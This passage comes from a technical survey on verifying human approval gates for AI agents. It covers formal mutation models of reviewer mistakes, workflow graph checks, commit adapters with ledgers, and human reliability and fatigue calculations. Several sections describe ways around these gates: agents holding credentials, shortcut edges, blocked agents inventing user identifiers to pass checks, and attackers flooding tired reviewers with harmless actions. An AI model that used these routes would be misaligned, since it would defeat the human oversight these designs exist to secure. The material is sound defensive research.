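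A second check can reveal this error by testing whether the model has at least one trace in which the agent deletes a list. Sempreboni and Viganò ran such a check, which they call the functional goal, on the mutated Oyster models in their results table. All of the models passed, so a correct journey was still possible in each.

But a correct journey may be possible even if the run with the mistake always gets stuck. An analyst of the database procedure should therefore also use Tamarin to search for a trace in which Ben skips his inspection and the agent deletes the list anyway. If no such trace exists, the analyst can report that the gate blocks this mistake, which is more informative than "no attack found". If one does exist, it violates Goal 1 unless two other people inspected the list.

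### The four mutations in the database example

The following application is the author's illustration, worked out by hand without running Tamarin. A reviewer has three actions: opening the list, inspecting it and approving it. Opening and approving send a message to the gate, but inspecting does not. Written as a formula, Goal 1 requires inspections by two different people before any deletion:

for all lists L and times t: Delete(L) @ t ⇒ there are people p and q and times i and j with Inspect(p, L) @ i, Inspect(q, L) @ j, i < t, j < t and p ≠ q

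The simple gate deletes a list as soon as it has two approvals. The table applies one mutation at a time.

| Mutation | Trace | Goal 1 | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | Anna inspects and approves, Ben approves without inspecting, the agent deletes | Fails | None that the gate can fully enforce |
| Add | Anna inspects and approves, Anna approves again, the agent deletes | Fails | The two approvals must come from different people |
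| Replace | Anna inspects and approves version 7, Ben inspects and approves version 6, the agent deletes version 7 | Fails if the gate ignores the version | Each approval must identify the exact list |
| Disorder | Anna inspects and approves, Ben approves, the agent deletes, Ben inspects | Fails | The gate must refuse an approval from anyone who has not opened the list |

The add mutation is dangerous because the gate's rule requires approvals from x and y but lets both stand for Anna. Her two clicks put the fact Approval(Anna, L) into the state twice, and the gate accepts the two copies as approvals from two reviewers. Adding the condition x ≠ y to the rule fixes this.

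An analyst can make the same omission in the goal. Without "p ≠ q", Anna's single inspection would satisfy the formula, because p and q could both be Anna and i and j could be the same moment. An analyst who forgot the condition in both places could get a valid proof for a procedure that one person can complete alone. Sempreboni and Viganò use a similar condition to distinguish the passenger's two cards.

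Real gates compare user accounts rather than people. If Anna also has an administrator account, she can approve once from each account and pass the repaired rule. The company therefore has to link every account with approval rights to one person and make the gate compare the people. This link is an assumption in the model, so if the company later gives Anna a departed colleague's account, the proof remains valid but no longer describes the real system.

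In the replace case, the rule given earlier blocks the deletion because both approvals must name L. But a programmer might shorten the approval message to a bare "yes" attached to the request, as Google shortened the signed statement. Ben's approval of version 6 would then count for version 7. To prevent this, the gate can attach a digital fingerprint of the list to each approval, and the agent must delete only the list with that fingerprint.

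Writing Goal 1 as a formula also shows that it is too weak. Suppose Anna and Ben both inspect the list and reject it, and the agent deletes it anyway. The formula is satisfied, since two different people inspected the list before the deletion. It would also accept a Ben who approves first and reads the list before the deletion starts, even if he then discovers an error and cannot withdraw his approval. A stronger goal requires each of two different people to inspect the list and then approve it, both before the deletion:

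Delete(L) @ t ⇒ there are people p ≠ q with Inspect(p, L) @ i, Approve(p, L) @ k, Inspect(q, L) @ j, Approve(q, L) @ m, i < k < t and j < m < t

The skip case is different because the gate receives no message when someone inspects a list. An analyst could replace "Inspect" with "Open" in the goal and get a proof, but it would show only that two people had opened the list. The repair for the disorder case has the same weakness.

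### Other models of human mistakes

In *A Formal Approach For Modelling And Analysing Surgical Procedures (Extended Version)*, Sandu, Borgo and colleagues (2024) applied skip and replace mutations to a model of two stages of a prostate operation. In the cutting stage, the surgeon asks for clips, the nurse provides them, the assistant applies them to prevent bleeding and reports this, and the surgeon cuts only after that. The model represents an action and the message reporting it as separate events, so it can include an assistant who reports that the clips are in place without having applied any.

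This is the surgical counterpart of a nominal review. It needs no matching mutation, because the surgeon receives the expected message and continues as prescribed. The same is true when Ben approves without inspecting. The violation occurs in the gate as specified, so the developers cannot dismiss it as a false positive. An analyst who modelled only messages would miss it, because Ben sends the same messages as a careful reviewer.

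Sandu and colleagues used another program, UPPAAL, to test four safety properties, such as "the surgeon cuts only after the assistant has applied clips". That property held without mutations, but with mutations UPPAAL found violations of all four. In one trace, the surgeon cut through tissue that the assistant should first have cauterised, which might be harmless if there was no bleeding. They therefore want a surgeon to judge whether each trace is an error or a legitimate shortcut. They analysed the two stages separately because a model of the whole operation would have had too many states for UPPAAL.

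*Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols (Full Version)* (Basin, Radomirović and Schmid) also uses Tamarin but starts from the human's limitations instead of a list of mutations. *Human Errors in Security Protocols* (Radomirovic, 2016) distinguishes untrained people, who may depart from the protocol in any way, from trained people, who generally follow rules. A proof that holds for untrained people covers even mistakes that nobody thought of. But no such proof exists for Goal 1, because a reviewer who may do anything may approve without inspecting. Rules for trained people are more useful here because they let the analyst state which duties the procedure can rely on.

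According to Sempreboni and Viganò, Basin and colleagues consider only situations with an active attacker, such as one who gets a person to enter information on the wrong device. X-Men can also find failures that arise without an attacker. Sempreboni and Viganò call their set of human deviations "to some extent wider", but they also say that Basin and colleagues' model lets a person send and receive any message. The clearer difference is that X-Men adapts the machines to the person's mistake.

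Mistakes can also combine. In *Modelling human threats in security ceremonies*, Bella, Giustolisi and Schürmann (2022) arrange combinations of four human threats in a *lattice*, which orders them by the threats they include, and check the security properties for each combination. In the database example, a gate might withstand a repeated approval and a missing approval separately but fail when both occur, because Anna's second click could count in place of Ben's missing approval.

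In *Using Task Analytic Models and Phenotypes of Erroneous Human Behavior*, Bolton and Bass model the operator's task rather than an exchange of messages. A *task model* breaks a job down into activities and single actions and normally describes only correct behaviour. A *phenotype* is the visible form of an error, such as an omission or a repetition, whatever its cause. Bolton and Bass automatically generate versions of the task model that contain such errors and combine them with a model of the machine. A program called a model checker then searches the combined model for violations of a safety property. The search covers a limited number of mistakes per run, because each additional one increases the number of states, so a proof with a limit of two mistakes would not cover a run with three.

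In *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human-automation interaction using model checking* (2012), Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu tested the approach on a radiation therapy machine. One of the generated mistakes exposed a potential problem, and they presented a design change that prevents it.

The choice of phenotypes also matters, because none of the four mutations covers an action that is correct and in the right order but late, such as an approval given after the list has gone out of date. Askarpour (2020), in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics*, reports a classification of eight simple forms of error. Omission, repetition, reversed order and replacement correspond roughly to the four mutations, but the classification also includes actions that come too early or too late. Quamara and Viganò plan to add mutations for expired codes and links.

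Phenotypes describe what a person does but not why. In *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, Bolton and Bass derive mistakes from how people misapply their knowledge of how to carry out a task. For example, Ben might believe that he needs to inspect only lists with more than 100 records. He would then skip every shorter list, and knowing the cause would help the company correct the mistake.

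### No model of an AI reviewer

None of these studies models a person who reviews the output or actions of an AI system. They model passengers, visitors, surgical teams, machine operators and people logging in to a service. The nearest case is at Poste Italiane, where the kiosk notifies an employee that a visitor has arrived and requests consent to let the visitor in. The employee therefore reviews an action that an AI-driven system is about to take. But Quamara and Viganò's formal model includes only the visitor and the kiosk, and omits both the employee and the conversation with the language model.

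The methods should also work for approval gates in agent software, because requests and approvals are messages with a fixed form. The AI agent is harder to model because a real agent can write any summary and may mislead the reviewers, whereas the agent in the database example follows fixed rules. An analyst could treat the agent as an attacker who controls everything Anna and Ben read, much as Sempreboni and Viganò did with the dishonest application in the Google case. A proof of Goal 1 would then hold for every possible summary, as long as both reviewers still open and inspect the full list.

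Even this proof would not cover honest misjudgements, because the stronger version of Goal 1 also holds when Anna and Ben both overlook the same mistake. The analyst could add a goal about harm, but it would fail if the model allowed both reviewers to misjudge the same list. Whether such a failure is acceptable depends on how often it happens, and ordinary traces don't include frequencies. *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior* (Bolton, Zheng and Kang) adds error probabilities to the formal analysis, but someone has to estimate them first.

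## Workflow checks that prevent skipped approvals

An analyst writes the model of the procedure for a formal proof by hand, and it may differ from the software the company runs. This is less of a problem when developers build an agent as an explicit graph of steps, because a program can extract the model from the agent's code. A graph check searches for routes that bypass an approval gate, whereas mutations change what people do at the gate.

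### Removing the gate

In a *workflow graph*, each node is a step, such as a call to a language model, a database command or a human review. Each directed edge is a permitted move from one step to the next. The check is whether every path from the start to an irreversible action passes through an approval gate.

To check whether an agent can skip approval, a program can remove the approval gate and its edges from the workflow graph, follow the remaining edges from the start, and mark every step it reaches. If the action is marked, the agent can reach it without approval; otherwise, every path to it goes through the gate. This avoids checking paths one by one, which may never end because a single loop creates infinitely many.

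A small version of the database workflow has five nodes. Ben receives each request after Anna, and a rejection ends the run:

Start → Agent → Anna → Ben → Delete

Suppose a developer adds one of two shortcuts. The maintenance script adds the edge Agent → Delete, and a timeout that releases the request if Ben does not answer adds the edge Anna → Delete.

| Shortcut | Nodes removed | Nodes still reachable | Result |
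|---|---|---|---|
| Agent → Delete | Anna and Ben | Start, Agent, Delete | Fails: nobody has to approve |
| Anna → Delete | Anna and Ben | Start, Agent | Passes |
| Anna → Delete | Ben | Start, Agent, Anna, Delete | Fails: Anna's approval is enough |
| None | Anna | Start, Agent | Passes |
| None | Ben | Start, Agent, Anna | Passes |

The timeout workflow passes when the developer removes both reviewers together, because that test shows only that every path includes at least one of them. Goal 1 requires two people, so the developer has to remove each reviewer separately.

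The test can also miss a loop. If the agent may continue to another list after a deletion, the graph has an edge Delete → Delete. Every path from the start still passes through Anna and Ben, but the agent can delete the second list without review. To find this, the developer can remove the reviewers from the graph and search again from Delete. If the search leads back to Delete, one round of approvals can cover several deletions.

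### What Agentproof checks

Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, automate this kind of analysis for four agent frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. LangGraph developers declare nodes and edges directly. In CrewAI, the order follows from a list of tasks, and in Google ADK from the way developers nest agents inside one another. Agentproof converts all of these into one type of graph and labels each node, for example as a model call, a tool or a human step. It then runs six checks:

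- the start leads to every exit;
- every step that the agent can reach leads to an exit;
- no step other than an exit is a dead end;
- every edge out of a router, a step that chooses the next branch, carries the label "conditional";
- every tool step names its tools;
- the graph contains a human step.

The last check is much weaker than the path property. A workflow with a human review in one branch and an unguarded deletion in another still passes. The remove-the-gate test is an optional variant that requires the developer to list the sensitive tools. It removes all human steps at once, so it would pass the timeout workflow. When a check fails, Agentproof can print a path that shows the defect, such as Start → Agent → Delete.

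Developers can also write rules about the order of events, and Agentproof checks them against every path in the graph. One example rule for software deployments requires an approval after each deployment and before the next one begins. An approval an hour after the deployment satisfies this rule, and Agentproof would also report no violation for a single deployment that nobody ever approves. The rule language has no operators for past events, which would be the natural way to require an earlier approval. The path test is therefore the better choice for an approval gate.

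Xavier and colleagues tried the program on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 steps, which they wrote themselves with typical defects built in. Five workflows had structural defects, such as an email draft with no connection to the sending step. Ten had no human step, so this count does not measure how many workflows had a route around an existing gate. They also consider some of the ten arguable because the tasks were low-risk. Excluding the arguable cases, they report a precision of 0.75 for this check, with one false positive. If that figure covers the same ten workflows, only three were clear violations and six were arguable.

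Agentproof can find planted defects, but the results don't measure how common such defects are in practice. The checks are fast enough to run before every release, since checking a synthetic graph with 5,000 nodes took about 105 milliseconds.

A correct test can still give a wrong answer if the extracted graph is wrong. In LangGraph, Agentproof identifies human steps by looking for "human" in the name, so it would misclassify a step called "manager_approval" as a model call and raise a false alarm. More dangerously, it could count a step called "human_readable_summary" as a human review although no person takes part, and the path test would then pass a workflow with no gate. Xavier and colleagues plan to look for LangGraph's own pause markers instead.

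### Approvals kept outside the workflow

A graph check before release does not show that a particular deletion had a valid approval. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to systems that collect approvals in an interface or log outside the state of the workflow that carries out the action.

If Anna and Ben approve requests on a web page but the agent holds the database password, the agent can delete records without their approval. Before agents, the person who approved a code change usually also held the login used to put it into effect. Agent software often separates approval from execution.

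The approval may also be out of date, because the list or the company's rules have changed since Anna made her decision. Or the log may record only "Anna approved", without the version of the list, what was on her screen or which rules applied.

Such failures have occurred in deployed products. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security advisories for since-fixed flaws in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval remained usable after a relevant fact had changed, for example after someone rewrote an approved script. The advisories do not show how common these flaws are.

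### The contract in Guarded Commits

Bindschaedler and colleagues give the credential for the irreversible action to a small program, the *commit adapter*, and keep it from the agent. Before the adapter acts, the system must add the decision and the evidence behind it to a *ledger*, a record that allows additions but no changes. The adapter carries out the action only if four conditions hold:

1. **Path:** the steps that the workflow actually took match a checked plan and include the gate required for that path. The language model does not supply this record of steps.
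2. **Rules:** the decision was made under the same policy version and ledger state that the system fixed at the start of the transaction.
3. **Item:** the digital fingerprint of the item matches the one in the decision record. If the reviewer edited the item, the record contains fingerprints of the original, the edit and the result.
4. **Reuse and automation:** if the system reuses an earlier decision, the policy must be the same, the evidence must be equivalent and the earlier reviewer must have valid authorisation. If an automation rule replaces the reviewer, the rule's own checks must pass. Reuse also requires a new record.

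In the database example, the adapter would block a deletion if the agent had added 50 records after the approval, because the fingerprint would no longer match. The ledger also stores the evidence and the version of the software that displayed it, so an investigator can reconstruct what the interface showed.

The design covers one decision-maker per gate. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave approvals by several people to future work, so the company would have to extend the design for Goal 1. They also assume that the agent cannot get the credential. This is often false for coding tools on a developer's own computer, which typically run commands with access to the user's credentials.

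An approval may no longer be justified even if the fingerprint still matches, for example because a customer on the list has reactivated their account. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires the approval to be in force at the moment of the action, and the facts it depends on to be current. The same approval must meet both conditions. Suppose Anna approves version 7 of a list, then approves version 8 but withdraws only the second approval. If a gate checks separately for an approval in force and an approval of the current version, both checks will pass, although no valid approval covers version 8.

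Santos-Grueiro tested this approach on coding tasks in which someone revoked the approval to publish after the agent had seen it. A service that checked only the resource, not the approval, published all 12 changes, while the protected service published none. The company must still declare which facts matter, because the gate cannot check a fact that the policy omits.

### What the Guarded Commits evaluation measured

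Bindschaedler and colleagues first tested the path check on 999 synthetic plans, some of which had a missing gate, the wrong type of gate or a gate that covered only some paths. The check accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. They describe this as a unit test of the algorithm, and it does not measure whether a real agent could get around the adapter.

The researchers then reconstructed decision records from 271,035 past cases in three public datasets: code changes written by agents, machine translations of Wikipedia articles, and suggestions from a writing assistant. Wherever the dataset contained the reviewed item, the reconstructed item matched its recorded fingerprint. This shows that the records can preserve an item exactly, but they did not compare the design with an approval system in use.

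The paper also simulated how many human reviews the system could avoid. In one setup, the system only reused decisions from matching cases; in the other, it also applied automation rules, such as skipping review for code changes that affected only documentation. The table gives the share of all cases in which the system avoided a review, followed by the share in which its decision differed from the recorded human one.

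| Dataset | Reuse: avoided / differed | Reuse and rules: avoided / differed |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 0.9% / 0.04% | 8.5% / 0.1% |
| Translations | 16.8% / 5.3% | 25.0% / 10.6% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% / 27.6% | 72.0% / 27.6% |

The translation rule skipped review for short, low-risk passages that passed automatic checks. It avoided a further 8.21% of reviews and added 5.20 percentage points of disagreement, so the human had decided differently in about 63% of the newly skipped cases. Some of these differences may be stylistic, and Bindschaedler and colleagues do not treat disagreement as error. But the result matters for human review because the contract allows an authorised rule to decide in place of a person. To meet Goal 1, the database company would have to forbid both automation rules and the reuse of old decisions.

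### Checks before and during a run

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying safety rules for agents, verifying that plans follow the rules, and enforcing them. It classes Agentproof as verification before execution. *Guarded Commits* is not among the 38 studies, but it fits the review's definition of runtime enforcement because the adapter blocks actions just before they happen.

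A check before release covers every path in the graph, including rare ones, but Dantas and colleagues point out that it needs a finite graph fixed in advance. Most realistic agents choose their steps as they go. If the database agent can write and run any command, the graph may show the deletion only as a "run command" node. A commit adapter can handle this case if it is the only route to the database, but it may stop a faulty workflow only after the agent has done hours of work.

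The survey also describes an experiment that supports keeping credentials away from the agent. Enforcement software intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions on simulated customer-service tasks, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because blocked agents made up user identifiers to get past the checks. An agent blocked by an approval check may likewise try to get around it with the maintenance script.

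Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as "Very Low", meaning that further studies would probably change the figures substantially. They give the same rating to the claim that static graph checks find structural defects in under a second, because it is based only on Agentproof's 18 workflows. The logic of the remove-the-gate test does not depend on those workflows, but its usefulness in real projects needs more evidence.

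### A recorded approval is not an inspection

Suppose the company extends the adapter to require two people, and Ben approves the correct list after barely looking at it. The path includes his approval, the fingerprint matches and the ledger contains all the evidence, so the adapter deletes the records. The contract doesn't show that a reviewer read the evidence, and Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the reviewer decided correctly.

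*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) treats a signed approval record only as evidence that an approval was recorded. The signature protects the record against later denial or alteration, but showing that every deletion had an approval requires more evidence. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that this evidence must rule out unrecorded actions, which a log written by the agent cannot do on its own. The database's own access log could supply that evidence if the agent cannot alter it.

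Showing reviewers the evidence directly makes it easier to inspect. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came simply from giving reviewers the evidence, although a confident but wrong summary could create new automation bias. A gate can also require the reviewer to enter a value found only in the evidence.

Hospitals have tested a similar requirement to stop doctors from ordering drugs or tests on a computer with the wrong patient's record open. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes a randomised trial by Adelman and colleagues in which one group confirmed the patient's identity with a single click, another had to re-enter the patient's initials, gender and age, and a third did neither. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) cites a 41% reduction in errors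 from the trial and reports a 35% reduction in its own eight-week project, which introduced re-entry. Re-entry added 6.2 seconds to each ordering session at first, and 4.0 seconds for staff who were used to it.

These results make re-entry promising, but the researchers counted only orders that a doctor placed, promptly withdrew and then entered for another patient, according to the trial abstract reproduced by Washington University in St. Louis (2013). An order that stayed with the wrong patient because nobody noticed would not count. Checking three facts about one patient is also much easier than inspecting a list of 412 records.

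People can also meet such a requirement without doing the check it is meant to ensure. Many hospitals require nurses to scan a barcode on the patient's wristband before giving a drug. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, note that staff can scan a copy away from the bedside, which meets the system's requirement without confirming who the patient is. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* cites Koppel and colleagues, who documented 15 types of workaround, including attaching patient barcodes to computer carts.

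Stricter software can weaken other safeguards. Weatherford and colleagues report that when hospitals limited how many patient records staff could open at once, some staff used a colleague's login. The limit did not reduce wrong-patient errors. If Ben borrowed Anna's account for a similar reason, the database company could not tell whether two people had approved a list.

The database gate could make copying harder by requiring each reviewer to enter the closing date of a record chosen at random for them. Ben would then have to open the list, or have someone or some program do it for him. But he could still look up that one record and ignore the other 411.

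A better question would require Ben to give the latest closing date on the list and the cut-off date in the work order. To answer it himself, he would have to find both dates, and comparing them would reveal the accounts closed during 2020. However, the gate can check his answer only if it already has both dates, and then it could compare them and reject the list without him. The company needs Ben for questions that the software cannot settle, such as whether the client meant "inactive" to include suspended customers. The gate has no correct answer to check his against for those questions, unless someone has planted a case whose answer is already known.

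## Calculating how many harmful actions pass review

Goal 2 in the database example allows at most one harmful deletion per 1,000 requests. Whether a procedure meets this goal depends on how often the reviewers fail and how often they fail together. Nuclear engineers have long made similar calculations, because a reactor's safety can depend on an operator closing a valve and a colleague noticing if it is still open.

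### Human error probability

*Human reliability analysis* estimates how much people's errors add to the risk of a system. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), divides the work into three phases. Analysts identify possible errors, model how these combine with other failures, and assign a probability to each error. Hazard analysis and mutations can supply the errors for the first phase, but not the probabilities for the third.

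A *human error probability* is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make them. Suppose Ben reviews 1,000 requests, 10 of which are harmful, and approves 2 of the harmful ones. His probability of missing a harmful request, or miss rate, is 2 ÷ 10 = 20%. Dividing by all 1,000 requests would give 0.2%, which is too low because he could not make this error on the 990 harmless ones.

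If an accident requires two errors, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If either error is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate when they are small. In one of Kelly and Boring's examples, a reactor crew has to isolate part of the cooling system. The crew fails if it does not restore signal power (1%), does not restore control power (1%), or leaves two valves open. The probability of leaving the first valve open is 1%, and the probability for the second is 50%, so the valves contribute 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5%, and the total is 2.5%. The 50% makes sense if someone who has forgotten the first valve will often forget the second too. An analyst who gave each valve 1% and multiplied would get 0.01% for the valves, which is 50 times lower than 0.5%.

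Kelly and Boring put average performance between 1 error in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Exceptionally good performance may reach 1 in 100,000, and poor performance starts at about 1 in 10. They warn that regulation tempts people to push these figures unrealistically low.

### Dependence between two reviewers

The *Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction* (THERP) is one of the most widely used methods in the nuclear industry. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) presented it in a draft for the NRC. Swain and Guttmann expected its probabilities to be good enough for comparing different arrangements within a plant, and for rough comparisons between plants. This suits review procedures, since a company often needs to know which of two arrangements lets fewer harmful actions through.

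The handbook includes a table of probabilities that a checker will miss someone else's error. The estimates are for work in nuclear plants, and there is no reason to expect the same figures when Ben compares 412 records with a work order, so the 10% miss rate in the examples below is an assumption.

THERP accounts for dependence with five formulas, each giving the probability that a second action fails if the first has failed. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reproduces them from the handbook's final version. In the table, k is Ben's miss rate when his failures are independent of Anna's, and each reviewer alone misses 10% of harmful requests.

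| Dependence | Formula | Ben misses, given that Anna missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Yang and Park show that all five are versions of one formula:

probability that Ben misses, given that Anna missed = a + (1 − a) × k

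Here a is the degree of dependence, which is 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. It can be read as the share of cases in which Anna's failure carries over to Ben. At high dependence, he repeats her failure in half of the cases and misses the usual 10% of the rest, so he fails in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% of them. The second valve in the reactor example also fits this level, since a 1% chance of error becomes (1 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 50.5%.

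Assuming that reviewers err independently soon leads to absurd results. Ten such reviewers who each miss 10% of harmful requests would together miss only one in ten billion. Nuclear analysts may therefore take a very low joint probability as a sign that they have overlooked some dependence.

The analyst chooses the level by judgement, considering how closely the tasks are related and how near they are in place and time. The analyst might assign Anna and Ben a high level if they read the same summary on the same screen within an hour of each other. According to Yang and Park, the percentages assigned to the levels have no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

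The formulas also cannot represent reviewers who complement each other, because the result is never lower than k. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) compares THERP with the full range of dependence in probability theory, which includes *negative dependence*, where one person's error makes the next person's success more likely. Suppose Anna misses only wrong closing dates and Ben misses only suspended customers. Each could miss 10% of harmful lists, but together they would catch every list that has only one of these faults. Two reviewers can therefore catch more than they would if their errors were independent, and giving them different things to look for may help more than giving both the same training.

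### Goal 2 when reviewers skip inspections

The calculation for Goal 2 also requires the rate of skipped inspections. This example assumes that 10 in 1,000 requests are harmful, and that each reviewer approves 20% of lists without inspecting them and misses 10% of the harmful lists they do inspect. One reviewer therefore approves 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28% of harmful lists.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests approved | Harmful deletions per 1,000 requests |
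|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 28% | 2.8 |
| Two reviewers who skip independently | 0.28 × 0.28 = 7.84% | 0.78 |
| Two reviewers who skip on the same busy days | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 20.8% | 2.08 |

The same procedure meets Goal 2 if Anna and Ben skip inspections independently, but fails it if they skip on the same days. Their individual records would look identical in both cases, so the company would have to find out whether they skip inspections at the same time.

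The shared busy days give a degree of dependence of about 64%, between THERP's high and complete levels. Adding a third reviewer who skips on the same days would only lower harmful deletions from 2.08 to 2.01 per 1,000 requests. Even if both reviewers found every harmful list they inspected, 2 per 1,000 would remain. The company would do better to stop accepting approvals on busy days, or to give the second review to a team that is busy on different days. If the reviewers always skip the same requests, they can skip at most 9% of requests and still meet Goal 2.

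Misjudgements can also be dependent. If Anna and Ben skip independently but their misjudgements are highly dependent, 1.07 harmful deletions per 1,000 requests pass review, just above the limit. If an update to the agent doubled the share of harmful requests, the independent pair would let 1.57 through.

Human reliability analysts usually give a range instead of a single figure. An *error factor* of 5, which Kelly and Boring use in an example, means that the real probability could plausibly be five times lower or higher than the estimate. For a miss rate of 10%, the range is 2% to 50%. Across that range, the independent pair would let through between 0.47 and 3.6 harmful deletions per 1,000 requests, so the calculation cannot establish that the pair meets Goal 2. With shared busy days, the figure is between 2.0 and 4.0, and the procedure misses the goal at every value. The finding that shared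 skipping makes the procedure miss the goal is therefore much more robust than the estimate of 0.78.

### Error rates that change during a shift

The table above uses constant error rates, but reviewers tire, and they may miss more when rushed. Suppose an operator has to check each image from a drone before the drone flies on. A model can represent the operator with a *fatigue counter*, which goes up by one for every image, and a *workload level*, which is either low or high. When the counter reaches a set number, the operator changes from fresh to tired. The probability of missing something depends on both the fatigue counter and the workload level.

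An analyst can examine such a model with *probabilistic model checking*, in which a program calculates the probability of an outcome from all possible runs instead of sampling some of them, as a simulation does. The model is a *Markov chain* if chance alone determines what happens next, and a *Markov decision process* if someone can also make choices, such as whether the drone sends an image to the operator or takes another one first. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) also describes *synthesis*, in which a program looks for a strategy that makes the system meet a requirement.

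The same model can describe Ben when he is the only reviewer. Assume that he handles 40 requests per shift, that 1% of them are harmful, and that he is tired after 20. His invented miss rates are:

| Ben's state | Low workload | High workload |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 5% | 10% |
| Tired | 20% | 40% |

Without a break, Ben is fresh for half of the shift and tired for the other half. His average miss rate is 12.5% if the workload stays low and 25% if it stays high, which gives 1.25 to 2.5 harmful deletions per 1,000 requests. Goal 2 fails however the workload is distributed over the shift. If a break after 20 requests resets the counter, the range is 0.5 to 1.0, so Ben meets the goal even in the worst case. The range is more useful than an average because the company often cannot control when work arrives.

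This case is simple enough to calculate by hand. A program is needed when fatigue wears off gradually, requests queue up, or two reviewers tire at different speeds. Either way, the conclusion depends on assuming that a break makes Ben as accurate as he was in the morning.

### Reviewer attention as a limited budget

If reviewing one request makes a reviewer worse at the next, a company has to choose which requests a person should review. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) studied this choice for coding agents. A program called a guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. It allows actions that score below a threshold and *escalates* the others, sending them to a human reviewer.

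If the reviewer never made mistakes, escalating more actions could only improve safety. In Turan's calculation of the guard's costs, which assumes such a reviewer, the cheapest policy was to escalate almost everything. An action that the guard should have blocked cost 50 points if it got through, and a false alarm cost 1. Turan then simulated a reviewer who tires:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

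Here n is the number of actions the reviewer has received so far, C is the reviewer's capacity, and reliability is the probability of catching a dangerous action. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action among the first 25. The probability is 80% at the 35th action and 20% from the 65th onwards.

The test set contained 125 hard cases, including disguised commands and harmless actions that look alarming. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as requiring approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. Fixed rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the ambiguous ones. The table shows how many dangerous actions got through because the guard allowed them or the tired reviewer missed them.

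| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 actions | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 actions | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating the last third of the actions, which have the lowest risk scores, makes the result worse. Few of these actions are dangerous, but reviewing them uses up attention that the reviewer needs for riskier ones.

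An attacker could get a malicious action past review by hiding it among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A guard that escalated 26% blocked it until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions. With enough harmless actions, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against both guards.

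These results come from a simulation, not a study of human reviewers. Turan states that the decline in reliability is an assumption, and that the harm from escalating too much follows directly from that assumption. Turan also acknowledges that the mechanism isn't new. If the capacity were 125 actions, the formula would make the reviewer perfect throughout, and full escalation would be safest again. The formula also has no term for rest, so the simulated reviewer never recovers.

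Two thirds of the test actions were dangerous, compared with 1% in the database example, so the 64% is not a recommendation for real systems. Which actions are dangerous is also partly a matter of opinion. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

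The simulation shows that before adding more approval requests, a company would need to measure how quickly its reviewers' miss rate rises with the number of requests. Escalating fewer requests might help the company meet Goal 2, but the first deletion that the guard allows without inspection violates Goal 1.

### When checking pays

Review takes time as well as attention. If an AI system makes very few mistakes, the time spent finding them may be worth more than the damage they would cause. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates the point at which this happens. The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who shaved with two razors at once to save 44 seconds, then lost two minutes bandaging his throat.

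Lijo's model of checking uses four quantities:

- q is the share of AI outputs that contain an error.
- κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the time it takes to repair an error once someone has found it.
- c is the time an undetected error costs later.

At the start of a check, each minute has a probability of about q ÷ κ of revealing an error, and finding one saves c − R minutes. Checking therefore pays if q × (c − R) ÷ κ is greater than 1, which means that the error rate must exceed a threshold:

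q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

With Lijo's example values of κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 minutes, the threshold q† is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. A reviewer who minimises the total cost should not check the output of a system that errs less often than this. Above the threshold, the best checking time for a system with error rate q is κ × ln(q ÷ q†), where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives 12.3 minutes for an error rate of 10% and 50 seconds for 1%.

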